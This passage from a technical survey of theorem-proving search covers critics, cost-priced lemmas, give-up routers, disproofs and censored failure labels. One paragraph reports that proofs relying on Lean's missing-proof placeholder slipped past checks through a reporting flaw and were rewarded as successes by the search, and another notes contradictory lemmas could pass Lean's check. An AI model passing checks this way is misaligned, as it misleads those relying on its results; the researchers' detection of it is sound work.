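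Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, train the policy for the search that will use it. Ordinary training raises the probability of every tactic in a human proof with equal weight. A search that samples many tactics will find the probable ones anyway, so it gains more from training on the improbable ones. In their simplest method, a budget of N samples is spread evenly over the L steps of a known proof, which allows K = N/L tries at each step. If p_t is the policy's probability for the correct tactic at step t, the chance of completing the proof is

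(1 − (1 − p₁)^K) × (1 − (1 − p₂)^K) × … × (1 − (1 − p_L)^K)

Training the policy to maximize this product changes the weight of each step. With four tries per step, a tactic with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.27 and one with probability 0.05 gets 0.92. Ordinary training gives both a weight of 1.

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this on 458 library theorems whose known proofs have two to five steps, with 256 samples per theorem. The new training beat ordinary training under all six search methods. The difference was statistically significant for all but best-first search, where the result rose from 23.8% to 26.9%. They also derived a separate training loss for each search method. These losses beat ordinary training too, but the even spread did better in five of the six cases. Allowing for repeated tries seems to have mattered more than modelling the particular search.

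The calculation counts any departure from the known proof as a failed try that uses one sample. In a real search, a different tactic may lead to another proof, or into a branch that uses hundreds of samples. Ousherovitch and Tewari prove that no training rule based only on known proofs can account for this in every case, because two problems can be identical at every step of the known proof but differ in what happens after a mistake. A critic trained on past searches can learn those consequences, which is a reason to keep one even with a well-trained policy.

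### Where an ordering is not enough

A ranking puts some goal first even if every open goal is false, so a prover can use it to choose what to try next but not to decide whether to continue. The root's score in *Compile to Compress* lets the prover compare repairing a proof with starting again, but there is no score for giving up. Likewise, keeping the top half of the unproved statements always discards half of them, whether the prover could prove nearly all of them or none. A rule that weighs the chance of success against the resources needed for another attempt, like the one used by Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, needs both quantities on a meaningful scale.

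A ranking is also not enough to decide how to divide a budget. Suppose a prover has ten independent attempts to share between two theorems, and the aim is to prove as many theorems as possible on average. If each attempt has a 50% chance on the first theorem and a 10% chance on the second, the best division is four attempts on the first and six on the second. If the chances are 2% and 1%, all ten should go to the first. The first theorem is easier in both cases, so the ranking is the same even though the best division is different.

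A ranking is also not enough to choose between one hard subgoal and several easier ones. For example, halving every estimate can reverse that choice without changing the order of the subgoals.

Pairwise scores do not help compare sets of subgoals, because their sums are arbitrary. If one hard subgoal scores 1 and three easier ones score 2 each, the totals are 1 and 6, so the three easier subgoals rank first. Subtracting 3 from every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, but the totals become −2 and −3, so the hard subgoal ranks first.

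InternLM2.5-StepProver and BFS-Prover avoid this problem by scoring the whole list of open goals as one state. Their searches never have to combine separate scores, and the critic or policy has to account for how many goals are left. A prover that works on subgoals separately, such as HyperTree Proof Search, can reuse a subgoal's proof wherever that subgoal appears, but it needs scores that it can meaningfully combine.

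## Language-model provers that rate lemmas before proving them

Most of the critics described so far rate the goals left by a single tactic. Several provers of 2026 instead have a language model split a theorem into lemmas, each of which may take a long conversation or dozens of attempts to prove. Working on the wrong set of lemmas wastes a lot of computation, so these provers try to judge lemmas before using much computation on them. Some ratings come from a language model that reads the lemma, some from the errors in failed attempts, and some from simple counts of what the statement contains.

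### Pricing open goals in dollars

LEVER, the prover built by Jain and colleagues, estimates the remaining cost, in dollars, of proving each open goal. A language model first writes an informal proof of the whole theorem as a plan. To work on a goal, LEVER opens a conversation in which the model can compile Lean code, search Lean's library and run Python. The conversation normally ends with a Lean proof of the goal, which may rely on new, unproved lemmas. Once Lean has checked that these lemmas suffice, each becomes an open goal.

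The same language model then prices the new goals. Given a goal's Lean statement and 40 other goals with their actual costs, it either assigns the goal to one of seven cost bins or labels it false. The lowest bin is for goals under $0.016, the highest is for goals over $0.512, and each of the five in between covers a doubling of the cost. LEVER sets the price at the geometric mean of the bin's endpoints, so a goal in the bin from $0.064 to $0.128 gets a price of $0.09. The top bin, which has no upper end, has a fixed price of $0.72. A goal labeled false gets an infinite price. These pricing calls account for only 0.89% of LEVER's spending.

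The price is an estimate of remaining cost for this prover, using this language model. It does not include a separate probability of failure.

LEVER adds prices as it moves up the AND/OR graph, whereas HyperTree Proof Search multiplies probabilities. A decomposition's price is the sum of the prices of its open subgoals, and a goal's price is that of its cheapest decomposition. Prices exclude money already spent, because no later choice can recover it. LEVER follows the cheapest decompositions down from the theorem and works on the open goals it reaches, up to 25 at a time.

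A language model can split the same goal in many ways, so every goal also has the option of a fresh decomposition. LEVER prices this option with the original estimate V₀, corrected by what earlier decompositions of the goal actually cost. If there have been k of them, with costs v₁ to v_k, the corrected estimate V is given by

log V = (n log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log v_k) / (n + k), where n = σ²/ρ²

Here σ measures how much the effort spent varies between attempts at the same goal, and ρ measures the typical error of the language model's estimates of that effort, both on a logarithmic scale. The original estimate counts as much as n real attempts, where n is 1 if ρ equals σ and 1/4 if ρ is twice σ.

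For example, suppose n is 1, the original price is $0.10 and the first decomposition costs $0.40. The corrected estimate is $0.20, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. A second decomposition that also costs $0.40 raises it to $0.25. A failed attempt provides no cost to average, so LEVER adds σ, which Jain and colleagues measured as 0.615, to the logarithm of the estimate. This multiplies the estimate by e^0.615, or about 1.85, raising $0.20 to $0.37.

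Because its estimates of proof effort are noisy, LEVER replaces a decomposition only if the estimated effort for it is more than 1.85 times that for a new one, the same factor as before. The new conversation starts with a summary of the earlier attempts, including which lemmas were proved and which were reported false.

During a conversation, the model may also report that its goal is false and give an informal reason. LEVER then sets the price to infinity and abandons the decomposition without requiring a formal disproof, so a mistaken report can make it discard a good decomposition.

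### A rejected plan

Jain and colleagues trace one run in detail, on problem A3 of the 1972 Putnam competition. The problem is to find which functions on the interval from 0 to 1 preserve the convergence of running averages. The language model puts the theorem in the top bin, which gives the theorem a price of $0.72.

The first decomposition leaves three subgoals with a total price of $1.54. This is more than 1.85 × $0.72 = $1.33, so LEVER requests another decomposition without trying to prove any of the three. The second leaves two subgoals with a total price of $0.91. LEVER keeps this plan and proves both subgoals, which completes the proof. The whole run costs $1.75.

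The fixed price of the top bin contributed to the rejection. The total of $1.54 is consistent with two subgoals in the top bin and one at about $0.09. Two top-bin subgoals alone come to $1.44, which exceeds the limit of $1.33. When the theorem itself is priced at $0.72, any first plan that leaves two top-bin subgoals will be rejected, even if the plan is good and the theorem would actually cost several dollars to prove.

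The run also doesn't show whether rejecting the first plan saved money. Nobody tried to finish that plan, and the $1.75 includes the cost of producing it.

### Where LEVER's savings came from

LEVER is the system that solved 96.3% of the 80 Putnam problems in the $3-per-problem comparison mentioned earlier. The other system, an agent from NearAI, solved 80.0%. LEVER cost an average of $0.95 per problem, 34% less than the NearAI agent's $1.44.

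These averages count every unsolved problem at the full $3. Each system spent about $67 in total on the problems it solved, but LEVER solved 13 more. The costs also assume that both systems get the same discount for text the model has recently read. NearAI's agent benefits more from this discount because it rereads one long conversation. At the prices actually paid, it solved 86.3% of the problems, and LEVER's cost advantage shrank to 16%.

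Jain and colleagues credit the savings to how LEVER manages context. NearAI's agent keeps the whole proof and every compiler message in one conversation, which the model rereads at each turn, so it averages 42.0 million input tokens per problem. LEVER handles each subgoal in a separate, shorter conversation and averages 17.9 million, although it generates more output tokens.

The price estimates probably contributed much less. Jain and colleagues call useful rejections like the one above rare, and note that some redraws waste money because LEVER has already paid for the plan it drops. In this test, LEVER also uses the estimates to stop the model from splitting goals that are cheap enough to prove directly. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect either, because every run of LEVER used price estimates.

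### Estimates that are wrong on purpose

LEVER can also search for proofs with other qualities, such as shortness. The user chooses a quantity to minimize, such as proof length, and sets its weight λ. LEVER then minimizes the remaining cost plus λ times that quantity.

One such quality is topical impurity, the number of references to library theorems outside the subject of the statement. For example, a proof about areas that uses calculus may be less pure than one that cuts up a square. Jain and colleagues first estimated the impurity of every open goal as 0, since a proof may need no outside theorems. A fresh decomposition then always looked purer than an existing one, so LEVER kept drawing new ones and the graphs grew huge. Raising the estimate to 4 references for every open goal solved the problem. At λ = $0.10, this adds $0.40 to the price of each one.

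LEVER deliberately underestimates proof length. The language model predicts a length by choosing among seven bins, and LEVER multiplies the result by 0.2 so that it keeps looking for shorter proofs. The scaled values are therefore not forecasts of how long the proofs will be.

On 20 problems, LEVER's purest proofs had on average 42% fewer outside references than NearAI's original proofs, at $1.85 per problem. Asking NearAI's agent to rewrite its finished proofs cut outside references by 33%, at $2.88. Rewriting worked better for length. It shortened proofs by 31% at $1.83, while LEVER shortened them by 21% at $2.59. A finished proof can often be shortened locally, but making it purer may require a different argument from the start.

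### Deciding when to give up on a lemma

The prover by Rögnvaldsson and colleagues at ETH Zurich rates a lemma only after failing to prove it twice. A general-purpose language model first breaks a theorem into informal lemmas, and a second model translates them into Lean. A third, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, tries to prove the theorem with the lemmas as assumptions. If it succeeds, it then tries to prove the lemmas that the proof used. After the second failure and each later one, a component called the router decides whether to try again or discard the whole breakdown and start a new one.

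The router uses three inputs:

- the number of failed attempts so far
- the average similarity between the failed proofs
- the number of distinct error messages divided by the total number of errors

If five failed proofs produced 20 errors but only four distinct messages, the router's third input is 4/20, or 0.2. A low value suggests that the prover keeps failing for the same reason. The router does not take the lemma as an input.

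Logistic regression maps a weighted sum of these inputs to q, the probability that the next attempt will succeed. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues fitted the weights to simulated sequences of attempts on 42 Putnam problems. Each sequence ended at the first success or when the budget ran out. This makes q an estimate of solvability in the strict sense, for one prover and a budget of one attempt.

The router estimates the number of tokens c in the next attempt by averaging over the attempts so far. The prover continues if the success probability q is greater than λc. At the highest λ tested, 0.000004 per token, an attempt expected to use 20,000 tokens needs a success probability above 8%. At the lowest, the threshold is 0.04%, so the prover almost never gives up.

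The rule considers only the next attempt and applies in the same way to every lemma. Giving up on the last unproved lemma of a breakdown wastes the proofs of all the others, but neither q nor c reflects that loss.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues compared the router with a prover that makes a fixed number of attempts at each lemma. They varied λ for the router and the number of attempts for the fixed-attempt prover, then plotted computation against the share of problems solved. The router used 28.2% less computation on average over the solve rates that both could reach. In one comparison at similar solve rates, the router solved 43.7% of problems with 20.0 million units of computation, while the fixed-attempt prover solved 44.0% with 28.1 million.

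The 28.2% comes from one split of 85 problems into 42 for training and 43 for testing. Over 16 such splits, the average saving was 24.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.0% to 29.2%. The savings are simulated because the experiment replayed proof attempts generated in advance.

Some of the saving requires very little information. A router that used only the number of failed attempts reduced cost by 13.4%, compared with 25.8% for the full router. A rule that stopped after five consecutive attempts with the same error also did less well than the full router.

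A router that was also given each lemma's true success rate saved 71.9%. With random errors of about three percentage points in those rates, the saving fell to 27.7%, roughly the same as the real router's. Small errors matter because the decision often depends on a difference of a few percentage points. If the threshold is 2%, for instance, a three-point error can make a hopeless lemma look worth another attempt.

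The router partly carried over to a stronger prover. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 and different models for the breakdowns and translations, it saved 15.2% without retraining and 20.0% after retraining.

### Judging lemmas by their form

Quarry, the Rocq prover by Zhang and colleagues, has to choose a plan before it has seen any failures. At each goal that CoqHammer can't prove directly, a language model proposes up to eight plans, each consisting of lemmas and a proof of the goal from them. Rocq checks these proofs by temporarily assuming the lemmas. By default, Quarry then picks one plan and never tries the others at that goal.

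To choose the plan, Quarry scores each lemma's difficulty with a weighted sum of 28 features. Nine come from the statement as written, such as its length and its number of quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). The other 19 describe the goal after a standard command has moved its variables and assumptions into the list of hypotheses, which is closer to what CoqHammer will work on. They include the length of the remaining goal and the number of hypotheses.

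A plan's score is that of its hardest lemma, since the plan needs all of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a theorem that removing a certain vertex from a graph leaves the graph's maximum degree (the largest number of neighbours any vertex has) unchanged. CoqHammer could not prove the theorem, and neither could a language model in eight attempts at a complete proof. One plan had four lemmas with scores of 0.12, 0.38, 0.51 and 0.34, so it scored 0.51. Another scored 0.89 because one lemma needed a complicated induction. Quarry chose the first plan. CoqHammer proved the lemma that scored 0.12 directly, and Quarry proved the other three after splitting them again.

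The weights are learned from pairs of plans for the same goal, one that succeeded and one that failed. Training pushes the successful plan's score below the failed plan's by a fixed margin. As with InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic, only differences between scores matter, so a score of 0.51 is not a probability of failure or an amount of time.

The table shows the percentage of theorems that different versions proved in ten minutes each. The first benchmark covers various Rocq projects, the second is about graphs, and the third consists of program-verification problems translated from Rust.

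| Benchmark | CoqHammer alone | Quarry, no ranking | Quarry, 9 statement features | Quarry, all 28 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqGym100 | 19 | 51 | 49 | 55 |
| Wigderson100 | 22 | 49 | 51 | 52 |
| TransBench58 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 16 |

Ranking by all the features yielded nine more theorems out of 258. Most of Quarry's advantage over CoqHammer alone comes from splitting goals. The gains from ranking are not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 1.5 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model. On two of the three benchmarks, ranking by the nine statement features did worse than not ranking.

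Quarry scores a lemma without examining the definitions it uses, so a short statement about a complicated function can get a low difficulty score. It also does not check whether a lemma is true. If a plan depends on a short false lemma, Rocq will accept the proof that assumes it, and Quarry may give the lemma a low difficulty score based on its features.

### Filtering out false lemmas

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a measure of difficulty with a test for false lemmas. Its 8-billion-parameter model verifies programs in Lean by showing that a program's output always meets its specification. The model first splits the specification into lemmas, then tries to prove them.

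Their score for a decomposition has two factors. The first is 1 if the decomposition passes two checks and 0 otherwise. Lean must accept a proof of the original goal from the lemmas, and a tool called quickcheck, which tries up to 1,000 random inputs per lemma, must find no counterexample to any of them. Without quickcheck, the model could pass the Lean check with a contradictory lemma, such as one stating that a list is empty and has positive length, since anything follows from a contradiction.

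The second factor measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. It is based on the number of operators in each statement, counting both logical symbols such as "and" and "for all" and program operations such as taking a list's length. If the goal has d operators, the factor is 1 − D/d, or 0 if this is negative. D is a smooth maximum of the lemmas' operator counts, slightly above the largest count.

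One example is a program that finds the only number appearing once in a list where all the others appear twice. Its specification has 18 operators. A decomposition into two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators, has a D of about 8.3 at one setting of the smoothing. If both checks pass, the score is 1 − 8.3/18, or 0.54. No part of this formula is learned from proof attempts. A score of 0.54 means that the largest remaining statement has roughly half as many operators as the original, and that no counterexample was found.

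The score's clearest role is in training, where Li and colleagues used it as the reward for teaching the model to write decompositions. They also describe it as a way to rank decompositions during search, but their published search procedure generates one decomposition at a time and accepts it if it passes both checks. The procedure does use the operator count to choose which goal to split next, always taking the open goal with the most operators.

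On the three benchmarks, between 32% and 46% of runs produced at least one lemma with a counterexample. Quickcheck also found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 benchmark specifications, so no prover could have proved those 47. A lemma that passes the filter may still be false, because 1,000 random inputs can miss a rare counterexample.

The prover verified 62.0% of the 427 programs. The best earlier prover in the comparison, BFS-Prover-V2, verified 23.8% with 128 attempts per problem, but the two provers were allowed different amounts of computation. On one benchmark, training with the score as the reward raised the model's results by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Most of the performance came from the hierarchical search and earlier training on examples written by larger models.

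Counting operators does not work well outside program verification. Li and colleagues applied the second factor to 32 theorems that people had already divided into lemmas. It was positive for 9 of the 14 theorems about program correctness and zero for all the others, including ten from pure mathematics. For example, the proof of n + k ≤ m + k by induction has the induction step n + (j + 1) ≤ m + (j + 1). This step has more operators than the theorem and an extra hypothesis, so the decomposition scores zero even though both subgoals are easy.

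### Asking a language model for a rating

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) describes a prover that builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary English. Each node adds one step to the plan above it. A language model gives each step five quality scores from 0 to 100, and the prover averages them and divides by 100.

It also writes several complete Lean proofs based on the plan so far, and adds the share that compile to the rating. If a step gets scores of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and neither of two proofs compiles, its reward is 0.70 + 0 = 0.70. A step with an average score of 40 and one proof out of two that compiles gets 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. The search averages these rewards over visits and adds the same exploration bonus as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to choose which plan to extend.

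The rating is a judgment of quality rather than a prediction of a defined event, so a score of 70 need not match any particular success rate. Averaging five answers reduces random variation but not any error they share.

In the main experiments, the ratings influence only three decisions per theorem. The prover expands four nodes, adding four steps each time, and the first expansion is always at the root.

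The table gives results on the miniF2F test problems, with 32 proof attempts per problem. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 writes the proofs in every case. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete proofs, no plans | 82.4% |
| Search guided by ratings only | 81.6% |
| Search guided by ratings and compiled proofs | 84.2% |
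| The same, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as the critic | 86.1% |
| The same, with Kimina-Prover as the critic | 82.7% |

The search did no better than writing proofs without a plan when it was guided by ratings alone. Adding the share of proofs that compiled improved the result, but it isn't clear why. If a compiled proof has to prove the whole theorem, that share is zero until the problem is solved, so it can't help find the first proof. Changing the critic had a somewhat smaller effect. The gain with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 disappeared when the same model also wrote the plans.

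On 659 problems from PutnamBench, the full search solved 26 with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 18 for proofs without plans. With 128 attempts, the figures were 36 and 22, and all four figures come from single runs.

When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote the proofs instead, the search at first seemed to solve 27 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts. Bodla and Yang then had Lean list the axioms behind each proof and found that 11 proofs depended on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A flaw in how Lean reported errors had let these proofs pass the usual checks, so the search had rewarded them as successes.

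## Unproved, unprovable and false: what the training labels record

When a search ends without proving a goal, GPT-f's training data label the goal N, and HunyuanProver's label it −1. Each label covers false goals, true goals that needed a little more time, and goals that the search hardly examined.

### Failure as a censored observation

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event they are waiting for. If a medical trial ends after five years, the researchers know only that a surviving patient lived at least that long. A failed proof search is censored in the same way. The prover did not prove the goal with the effort it spent, but it might have with more.

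Suppose that 70 of 100 similar goals are provable, and that one attempt at a provable goal succeeds with probability 0.4. One attempt at each goal then yields about 28 proofs and 72 failures. More than half of the resulting negative labels (about 42 of 72) are for provable goals. A perfectly calibrated critic that estimates the chance of a proof in one attempt would give these goals an average value of 0.28, even though 70% of them are provable.

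Repeated failures do lower the chance that a goal is provable. If the attempts are independent, the chance after n failures is

0.7 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.3)

| Failed attempts | Chance that the goal is provable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

After five rounds, about five provable goals remain unproved alongside the 30 unprovable ones, so the chance that an unproved goal is provable is about 0.15. Further rounds lower this chance but never bring it to zero.

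### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The table assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent. Suppose instead that the prover always succeeds on 28 of the 70 provable goals and always fails on the other 42, because they need a trick that its policy never proposes. The first round again yields 28 proofs and 72 failures, but later rounds only repeat it. After five failures, the chance that a goal is provable is still 42/72, or 0.58, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is zero. It makes sense to stop trying such a goal, but not to conclude that it is false.

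Real attempts lie between these extremes. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reports a test of a DeepSeek-Prover model on 11 problems, with up to 64 attempts per run. The model found a proof in 75.3% of runs when each attempt started afresh, but in only 24.5% (27 of 110) when it could see its earlier failed proofs. Seven of those 27 runs succeeded at the first attempt. Adding Lean's error messages to the history left the total at 27. Eleven problems are too few to make the exact figures reliable, but a Qwen model also did worse when it could see its failed proofs. Repeated failures in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence that a goal can't be proved than the same number of separate failures.

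### Invalid goals and open goals

HyperTree Proof Search gives invalid goals a target of 0, including true goals for which the proof assistant rejected every sampled tactic. If Lean rejects 90% of the policy's tactics for some true goal, it will reject every tactic in 43% of samples of eight, but in only 0.6% of samples of 48. The label therefore depends heavily on how many tactics the search samples, a setting unrelated to the goal. Lample and colleagues point out that a sample in which every tactic fails also gives the search no information about which others to try.

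A false goal can go through a whole search without being labeled invalid. Lean still accepts `induction k` and many other tactics on the false goal left by `clear h`, so that goal can stay open and keep a soft target above 0.

*Monte Carlo Tableau Proof Search* (2016), an earlier paper on tree search for theorem proving, warned against treating a stuck branch as a lost game, since one wrong decision may be all that prevents a proof.

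Goals left open when the budget runs out are censored after very different amounts of search. One may have had three expansions and another 3,000, but GPT-f labels both N. Recording the number of expansions with the label would let a critic give the second failure more weight. LEVER does something similar by multiplying a goal's price by 1.85 after each failed attempt. Five failures in a row would raise the price about 22-fold without marking the goal as impossible.

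Some negative labels are certain about a proof attempt but don't show that the goal is unprovable. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) reward or penalize individual tactics to train a prover that writes whole proofs. If a proof fails, they mark the first tactic with an error, and every tactic after it, as failed. They correctly treat the chance of completing the proof from that point as zero, because no continuation can repair an earlier error. A different proof of the same goal may still succeed. This training raised the share of miniF2F problems that one prover solved within 64 attempts from 56.7% to 59.2%.

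### Proving the negation

A prover can show that a goal is unprovable by proving its negation, because a consistent formal system cannot contain proofs of both. Lean checks a disproof like any other proof, so the negative label is as reliable as a positive one.

The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its variables and hypotheses. For the goal left by `clear h`, the negation is that n + k ≤ m + k fails for some choice of numbers, and n = 1, m = 0 and k = 0 proves it. If a prover keeps n, m and k as arbitrary numbers and negates only the conclusion, it has to prove that n + k > m + k for all of them. This is also false, so the prover can prove neither the original goal nor the negated version.

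AlphaProof avoids the problem by moving all the hypotheses back into the statement before negating it. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean prover from Meta whose language model is likewise prompted to negate the entire theorem. The prompt also includes a warning that failing to prove a statement does not make it false.

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) used disproofs to save computation. They collected 869,659 mathematical problems from the web, had a language model translate them into Lean, and kept 712,073 statements after filtering. At least 20% of these, more than 140,000, were still incorrect. A prover that only looked for proofs would have spent its full budget on each incorrect statement. They therefore searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation in parallel, and stopped both searches as soon as one succeeded.

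Xin and colleagues negated each statement's conclusion but kept its hypotheses, so they needed a separate check for contradictory hypotheses, from which Lean can prove both a conclusion and its negation. One generated statement assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, which fails at z = 1. They caught such cases by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. They trained the prover on proofs of negations as well as ordinary proofs. DeepSeek-Prover has no critic, so the disproofs served as additional examples of how to write proofs, not as negative labels for the original statements.

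*HERMES* (2025) describes a similar parallel search for checking individual steps in a language model's informal reasoning. If the prover finds a proof of the step or of its negation within its sampling budget, the language model receives that proof.

Aristotle tries to prove and disprove goals in the same search. For each state with one goal, it adds a move to the goal's negation, so the search can divide its budget between the two. If it proves the negation, it can prune the original goal. The critic's negative examples include disproved goals, which are certainly false, and goals left unproved after a long search, some of which may be true.

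Jain and colleagues left formal disproofs out of LEVER because finding one can itself require a long search. When a statement can be tested on concrete inputs, searching for a counterexample often takes less computation, as with the random tests in Goedel-Code-Prover.

### How AlphaProof chooses what to attempt

AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. A component called the matchmaker chose which statement to attempt next and, at random, whether to try to prove or disprove it. According to the supplementary tables by Hubert and colleagues, it tried to disprove the statement 50% of the time and weighted each statement based on its recent results.

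| Status | Recent results | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | Fewer than eight attempts, or a mixture of successes and failures | 1.0 |
| Undecided | No success after at least eight attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | A disproof found | 0 |

If the weights are proportional to the chance of selection, 1,000 interesting statements, 10,000 undecided ones and a million fully proved ones would receive a third of the attempts per group. Disproved statements would receive none, however many there were, since a disproof settles the matter. Undecided statements never drop out, which is appropriate for censored results.

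The search budget also grows after failures. It starts at 250 simulations, each following one path down the search tree, and increases by 17% for every recent failure, up to a cap of 16,000. After eight failures it is about 880, and it would reach the cap after 27. For the extra training on variants of a single hard problem, the budget starts at 125 and doubles with each failure, so it would reach 16,000 after seven.

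Attempting disproofs changes what an undecided label means. In the earlier example, suppose that all 30 unprovable goals are false and that each attempt to disprove one succeeds with probability 0.4. After four failed attempts at proof alone, the chance that a goal is provable is 0.23. If four attempts at disproof have also failed, about nine provable goals and four false ones remain undecided, and the chance returns to 0.70 because proof and disproof attempts fail equally often. If each disproof attempt succeeded with probability 0.8 instead, the chance would rise to more than 0.99. An undecided label can therefore be evidence for or against a goal being provable, depending on whether proof or disproof attempts are more likely to succeed.

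AlphaProof's results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad show how much the ease of disproof varies. Some problems required finding an answer as well as proving it, so Google DeepMind had a language model generate 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. According to Hubert and colleagues, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1, 98% for problem 2 and 7% for problem 6. If exactly one of the 500 candidates was right, about five wrong ones would remain for problem 1 and about 464 for problem 6. Failure to disprove a candidate was therefore strong evidence that it was correct for problem 1, but almost no evidence for problem 6.

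### Misformalised statements

Some formal statements do not express the mathematics their writers intended. Proving or disproving such a statement gives it the correct label, but that label may be wrong for the original problem.

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean, and it proved eight. It also found short disproofs of several other statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. The formal version was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The maintainers have since corrected most of the faulty statements that h1 found.

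Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect, because they make a statement provable whatever its conclusion. Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in miniF2F and corrected them before evaluating AlphaProof. Machine translation produces many more mistakes. With one translation per problem, the final version of AlphaProof's translator got 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems right, but only a third of the combinatorics problems.

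AlphaProof trained even on the mistranslated problems, since it can learn from a proof or disproof of any precise statement. But false statements caused by translation errors may differ from the false subgoals that arise during a search. For example, a translator may omit the condition that a number is positive, while a bad tactic may replace a true inequality with a stronger, false one. A critic trained only on disproofs of translated problems could learn to recognise the first kind of mistake and miss the second. Aristotle's negative examples include false subgoals close to successful proofs, so they are more like the goals its critic evaluates.

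### What a critic could learn from disproofs

A critic trained on successes and timeouts can't distinguish a group of hard true goals from a mix of easy true goals and many false ones. The table compares two invented groups of 100 goals, where every unprovable goal is false.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Provable goals | 70 | 28 |
| Chance of proving a provable goal in one attempt | 0.4 | 1 |
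| Goals proved in the first attempt | 28 | 28 |
| Goals left unproved | 72 | 72 |
| Further proofs expected from a second attempt | 17 | 0 |

After one attempt per goal, each group has 28 positive and 72 negative labels, so the critic assigns both groups a value of 0.28, even though a second attempt would help only in group A.

Suppose the prover also tries to disprove every goal and succeeds with half of the false ones, 15 in group A and 36 in group B. A critic trained to predict three outcomes would give group A probabilities of 0.28 for proved, 0.15 for disproved and 0.57 for undecided. For group B, the probabilities would be 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36. The search could then give more time to goals like those in group A and try to disprove goals like those in group B.

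AlphaProof's critic doesn't learn to distinguish false statements from unproved ones. Half of the training attempts aim at disproof, but a disproof removes the original statement from the training pool without lowering the critic's estimate for it. Aristotle's critic does learn from disproved goals, but its training doesn't separate them from unproved ones, so a low value could mean that a goal is either false or hard.

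Even with three outcomes, the predicted chance of a disproof can be lower than the chance that a goal is false. A prediction of 0.15 could mean that 15% of such goals are false and the prover disproves them all, or that 30% are false and it disproves half. Failed disproofs are also censored, and the false goals that a prover disproves are probably the easier ones, such as those with small counterexamples. Repeated attempts with larger budgets would help separate these possibilities, but a statement that the formal system can neither prove nor disprove would stay undecided on any budget.

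## Combining the estimates of several subgoals

A decomposition proves its goal only if the prover proves every subgoal in it. A search that rates subgoals separately therefore has to combine their estimates into one. Provers mostly do this by multiplying probabilities, adding costs, or taking the worst subgoal's estimate.

### Product, sum and worst subgoal

The rules can give completely different results. The table compares three invented plans for the same theorem, with effort measured in search steps. The subgoals within each plan are all alike.

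| Plan | Subgoals | Chance of proving each | Cost of each | Product of chances | Worst chance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 60 |
| B | 4 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 80 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 30 |

The product favours plan A, the worst subgoal favours B, and the total cost favours C.

Multiplying the subgoals' values makes sense when each value estimates the probability that a subgoal can be proved, as in HyperTree Proof Search. The method requires the values to be actual probabilities and the outcomes to be independent. Lample and colleagues say they assume independence "for simplicity".

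The expected costs of several subgoals can be added, as in LEVER, even if the costs are not independent. The sum is correct only if each estimate is an arithmetic mean, and LEVER's estimates are geometric means, which are lower. Under the distribution that Jain and colleagues assume, with the spread they measured, the arithmetic mean cost of a goal is about 21% above its geometric mean. Using geometric means lowers the totals of all plans by a similar proportion, so it hardly affects the choice between them.

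Subgoals that several branches share are harder to handle, because the prover has to prove them only once. Jain and colleagues proved in Lean that exact estimates give exact totals if each use of a subgoal counts separately. If a shared subgoal counts only once, finding the proof with the lowest total is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. As a compromise, LEVER counts each shared subgoal toward only one of the goals that need it.

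The worst-subgoal rule needs only the order of the subgoals' estimates, since any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the same subgoal worst. The rule also suits estimates of elapsed time when separate computers work on all the subgoals at once, because the total time is that of the slowest subgoal.

*REAP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) applies this rule to predicted proof costs in an open Lean prover modelled on AlphaProof. If a tactic leaves subgoals with predicted costs of 3 and 12, their combined cost is 12. Proving the easier subgoal leaves the combined cost at 12, so the estimate does not reflect that progress, whereas a sum would fall from 15 to 12. A subgoal that the network has not yet evaluated counts as 0, so a new decomposition may look easier than it is.

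Zhang and colleagues justify the rule with a simple model of search. If a prover has b options at every step, finding a proof of L steps requires searching about b^L sequences. With two options per step, subgoals with proofs of 10 and 5 steps require searching about 1,024 and 32 sequences, so the harder one accounts for 97% of the total.

The smooth maximum in Goedel-Code-Prover fits the same model. Li and colleagues combine operator counts d₁ to d_n as

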